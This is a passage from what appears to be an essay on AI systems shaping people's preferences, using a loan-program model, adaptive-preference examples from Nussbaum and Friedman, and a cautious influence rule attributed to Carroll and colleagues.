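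In the model, the judgement of people who have lived with both outcomes does not settle which is better, because it depends on the order in which they experienced them. Nussbaum describes a case in which knowing both lives does make people's judgement convincing. She met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in India, who had not thought of themselves as malnourished until a government programme taught them about health. Afterwards they demanded clean water, and would not have chosen to go back to living as before. Older people at the model's lower outcome have also experienced both outcomes, and they now value a human decision at $12.60. Had the program stayed at its original $15 advantage, the same people would have valued one at $29.50.

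Reflection can also preserve the influence it is supposed to filter out. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she disapproves of herself for not wanting to. Her considered view is the product of her upbringing, and her reluctance may be more independent than that view. Similarly, someone raised to think that asking for a loan officer is backward might, on reflection, reject her wish to ask for one even though that wish is really her own.

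Carroll and colleagues suggest a cautious rule for cases where no single standard is best. An AI system may influence people only if they would judge the result at least as good as doing without the system, whichever outlook they could come to have. With an advantage of $15, the rule would forbid steering people towards the program, because each delegated decision is a $15 loss when measured by the original premium. With an advantage above $30, the rule would allow such steering. However, the rule often permits no influence at all, and it would have blocked some changes that people were later glad of.

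A regulator can put off choosing between the premiums by keeping the loan desk open, so that people with either premium can act on it. That would also satisfy Elster's test of freedom. But keeping the desk open gets harder as habits change. At the lower outcome, people bring 31% of decisions to the desk instead of 99%, so its fixed cost per decision more than triples. If the bank passes this increase on to customers, the program's advantage grows and more people delegate.
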